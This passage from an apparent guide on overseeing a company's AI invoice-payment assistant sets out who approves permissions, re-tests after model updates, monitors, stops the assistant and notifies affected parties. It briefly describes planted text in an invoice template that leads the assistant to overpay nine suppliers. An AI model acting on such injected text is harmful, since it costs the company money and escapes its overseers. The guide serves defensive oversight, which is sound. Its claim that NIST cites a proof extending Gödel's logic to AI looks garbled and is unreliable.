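Amer and colleagues propose three questions for anyone who wants to introduce or restrict an AI system: what exactly is being assured, what might be lost through a restriction, and who can question and repair the system. A company can also use these questions to check how it divides duties, because each one needs somebody who can answer it.

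The question about assurance helps identify vague job descriptions. For example, "The security team keeps the assistant safe" leaves out the threats, the conditions and the evidence. The engineer can answer for the approved list, and the tester can answer for the rate of misleading emails. Nobody can yet answer for how the assistant will behave with next year's model, so the company should record any forecast as an untested expectation.

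Security staff are badly placed to judge the burden of a security measure, because they rarely bear it. The redesigned assistant leaves the clerk with an extra hour of work a day, and the head of accounts will notice that long before the security team does. Some drawbacks are harder to see. Amer and colleagues point out that telling people a filter exists doesn't tell them what it removed, and that a restriction can suppress the message that would have revealed its flaws. If the filter blocks a supplier's complaint about the filter, the company may conclude that all is well. Suppliers therefore need a telephone number or some other way to reach a person without going through the assistant.

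On the question of repair, Amer and colleagues say that an overseer needs enough information, time and authority to question, refuse or revise what the system does. Blaming someone after a failure doesn't show that the person had any of these. They cite the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for when a person absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled.

The approval step mainly gives the company somebody to blame unless the clerk has the time, information and support to check payments properly. In an hour, the clerk can spend twenty minutes on each of three payments, but only 90 seconds on each of forty. The clerk also needs to see the original invoice, and needs a manager who won't complain when a refusal makes a payment late.

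### Duties for the company assistant

The table shows one way to divide the duties in a mid-sized company. In a smaller company, one person may have several duties and an outside firm may do some of the work, but someone in the company should still be accountable for it.

| Duty | Who holds it | Skills | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the assistant's permissions | Finance director, with written advice from the head of security | Knowing what each tool can reach and what the company can afford to lose | To refuse any connection or remove one, including those that staff add themselves |
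| Re-test after a model update | A security tester at the company, after the vendor's own tests | Writing new attacks, and knowing how little a small sample proves | To delay the update or keep the assistant switched off |
| Watch the assistant's conduct | Security staff on call, with the clerk checking payments | Tracing an action back to the text that led to it, and recognising an odd invoice | To see every log, including the vendor's, and to wake a manager |
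| Stop the assistant | Whoever is on call, or the clerk | Knowing what the pause button cuts off and how to pay urgent bills by hand | To stop it without asking, and without punishment for a false alarm |
| Tell affected parties | Head of operations, with legal advice | Writing plainly, and knowing the legal deadlines | To send a notice before anybody knows the full cause |

The finance director approves permissions because the decision is about how much money the company is prepared to risk. The head of security should still put any objection in writing, so that a later investigator can tell whether the director knew of the danger. Schwed recommends keeping a record of who changed an agent's permissions, document sources, tools or rules. Without that record, one hurried change can undo the approval without anyone noticing.

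The contract makes both the vendor and the company responsible for re-testing because the vendor can test the product, but only the company can test it with its own memory, suppliers and limits. Earlier results no longer apply once the model is replaced. NIST (2026) supports a move to continuous monitoring and updating, citing a mathematical proof that extends Gödel's logic to AI. The company should fund this work from a permanent budget, not as a one-off project.

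Stopping the assistant and restarting it should be separate decisions. Anyone who sees something wrong should be able to stop it, because a day's pause costs about €100. Restarting it deserves more care, and NIST, NSA and CISA list verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume work as a separate practice. The finance director could decide when to restart it, but only after the tester and the head of security have said what changed.

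Telling people about an outage also takes skill. SecureWorld's *CISA, Partners Issue Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Crisis Comms* reports that six agencies published a guide in September 2026 that treats communication during an outage as being as important as technical repair. The guide, CISA and FBI's *Communicating Under Pressure*, links to NICE job descriptions for roles including incident response, technical support, legal advice and executive leadership. It is for service providers, so it fits the assistant's vendor better than the company, but the company needs much the same mix of people.

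Reporting deadlines depend on what was lost and where. If the payroll file leaks in the EU, the company generally has 72 hours from discovering the leak to notify the regulator under data-protection law, and must also tell its employees if the risk to them is high. In the US, a federal rule that would require operators of critical infrastructure to report incidents was still awaiting White House review on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

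With these duties in place, nobody has to classify the nine overpayments before acting. The clerk notices that two suppliers have received too much and presses the button. The security staff on call save the invoices, prompts and logs before anyone changes them. The tester then runs invoices in both the old and new templates through the old and new models. If only the new model makes the mistake, and does so on both templates, the update is the likely cause and the vendor has to repair it. If both models fail only on the new template, the security team searches it for planted text.

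Meanwhile, the head of accounts asks the nine suppliers for the money back. The head of operations also warns the maker of the invoicing software, because other companies' assistants may be reading the same template.
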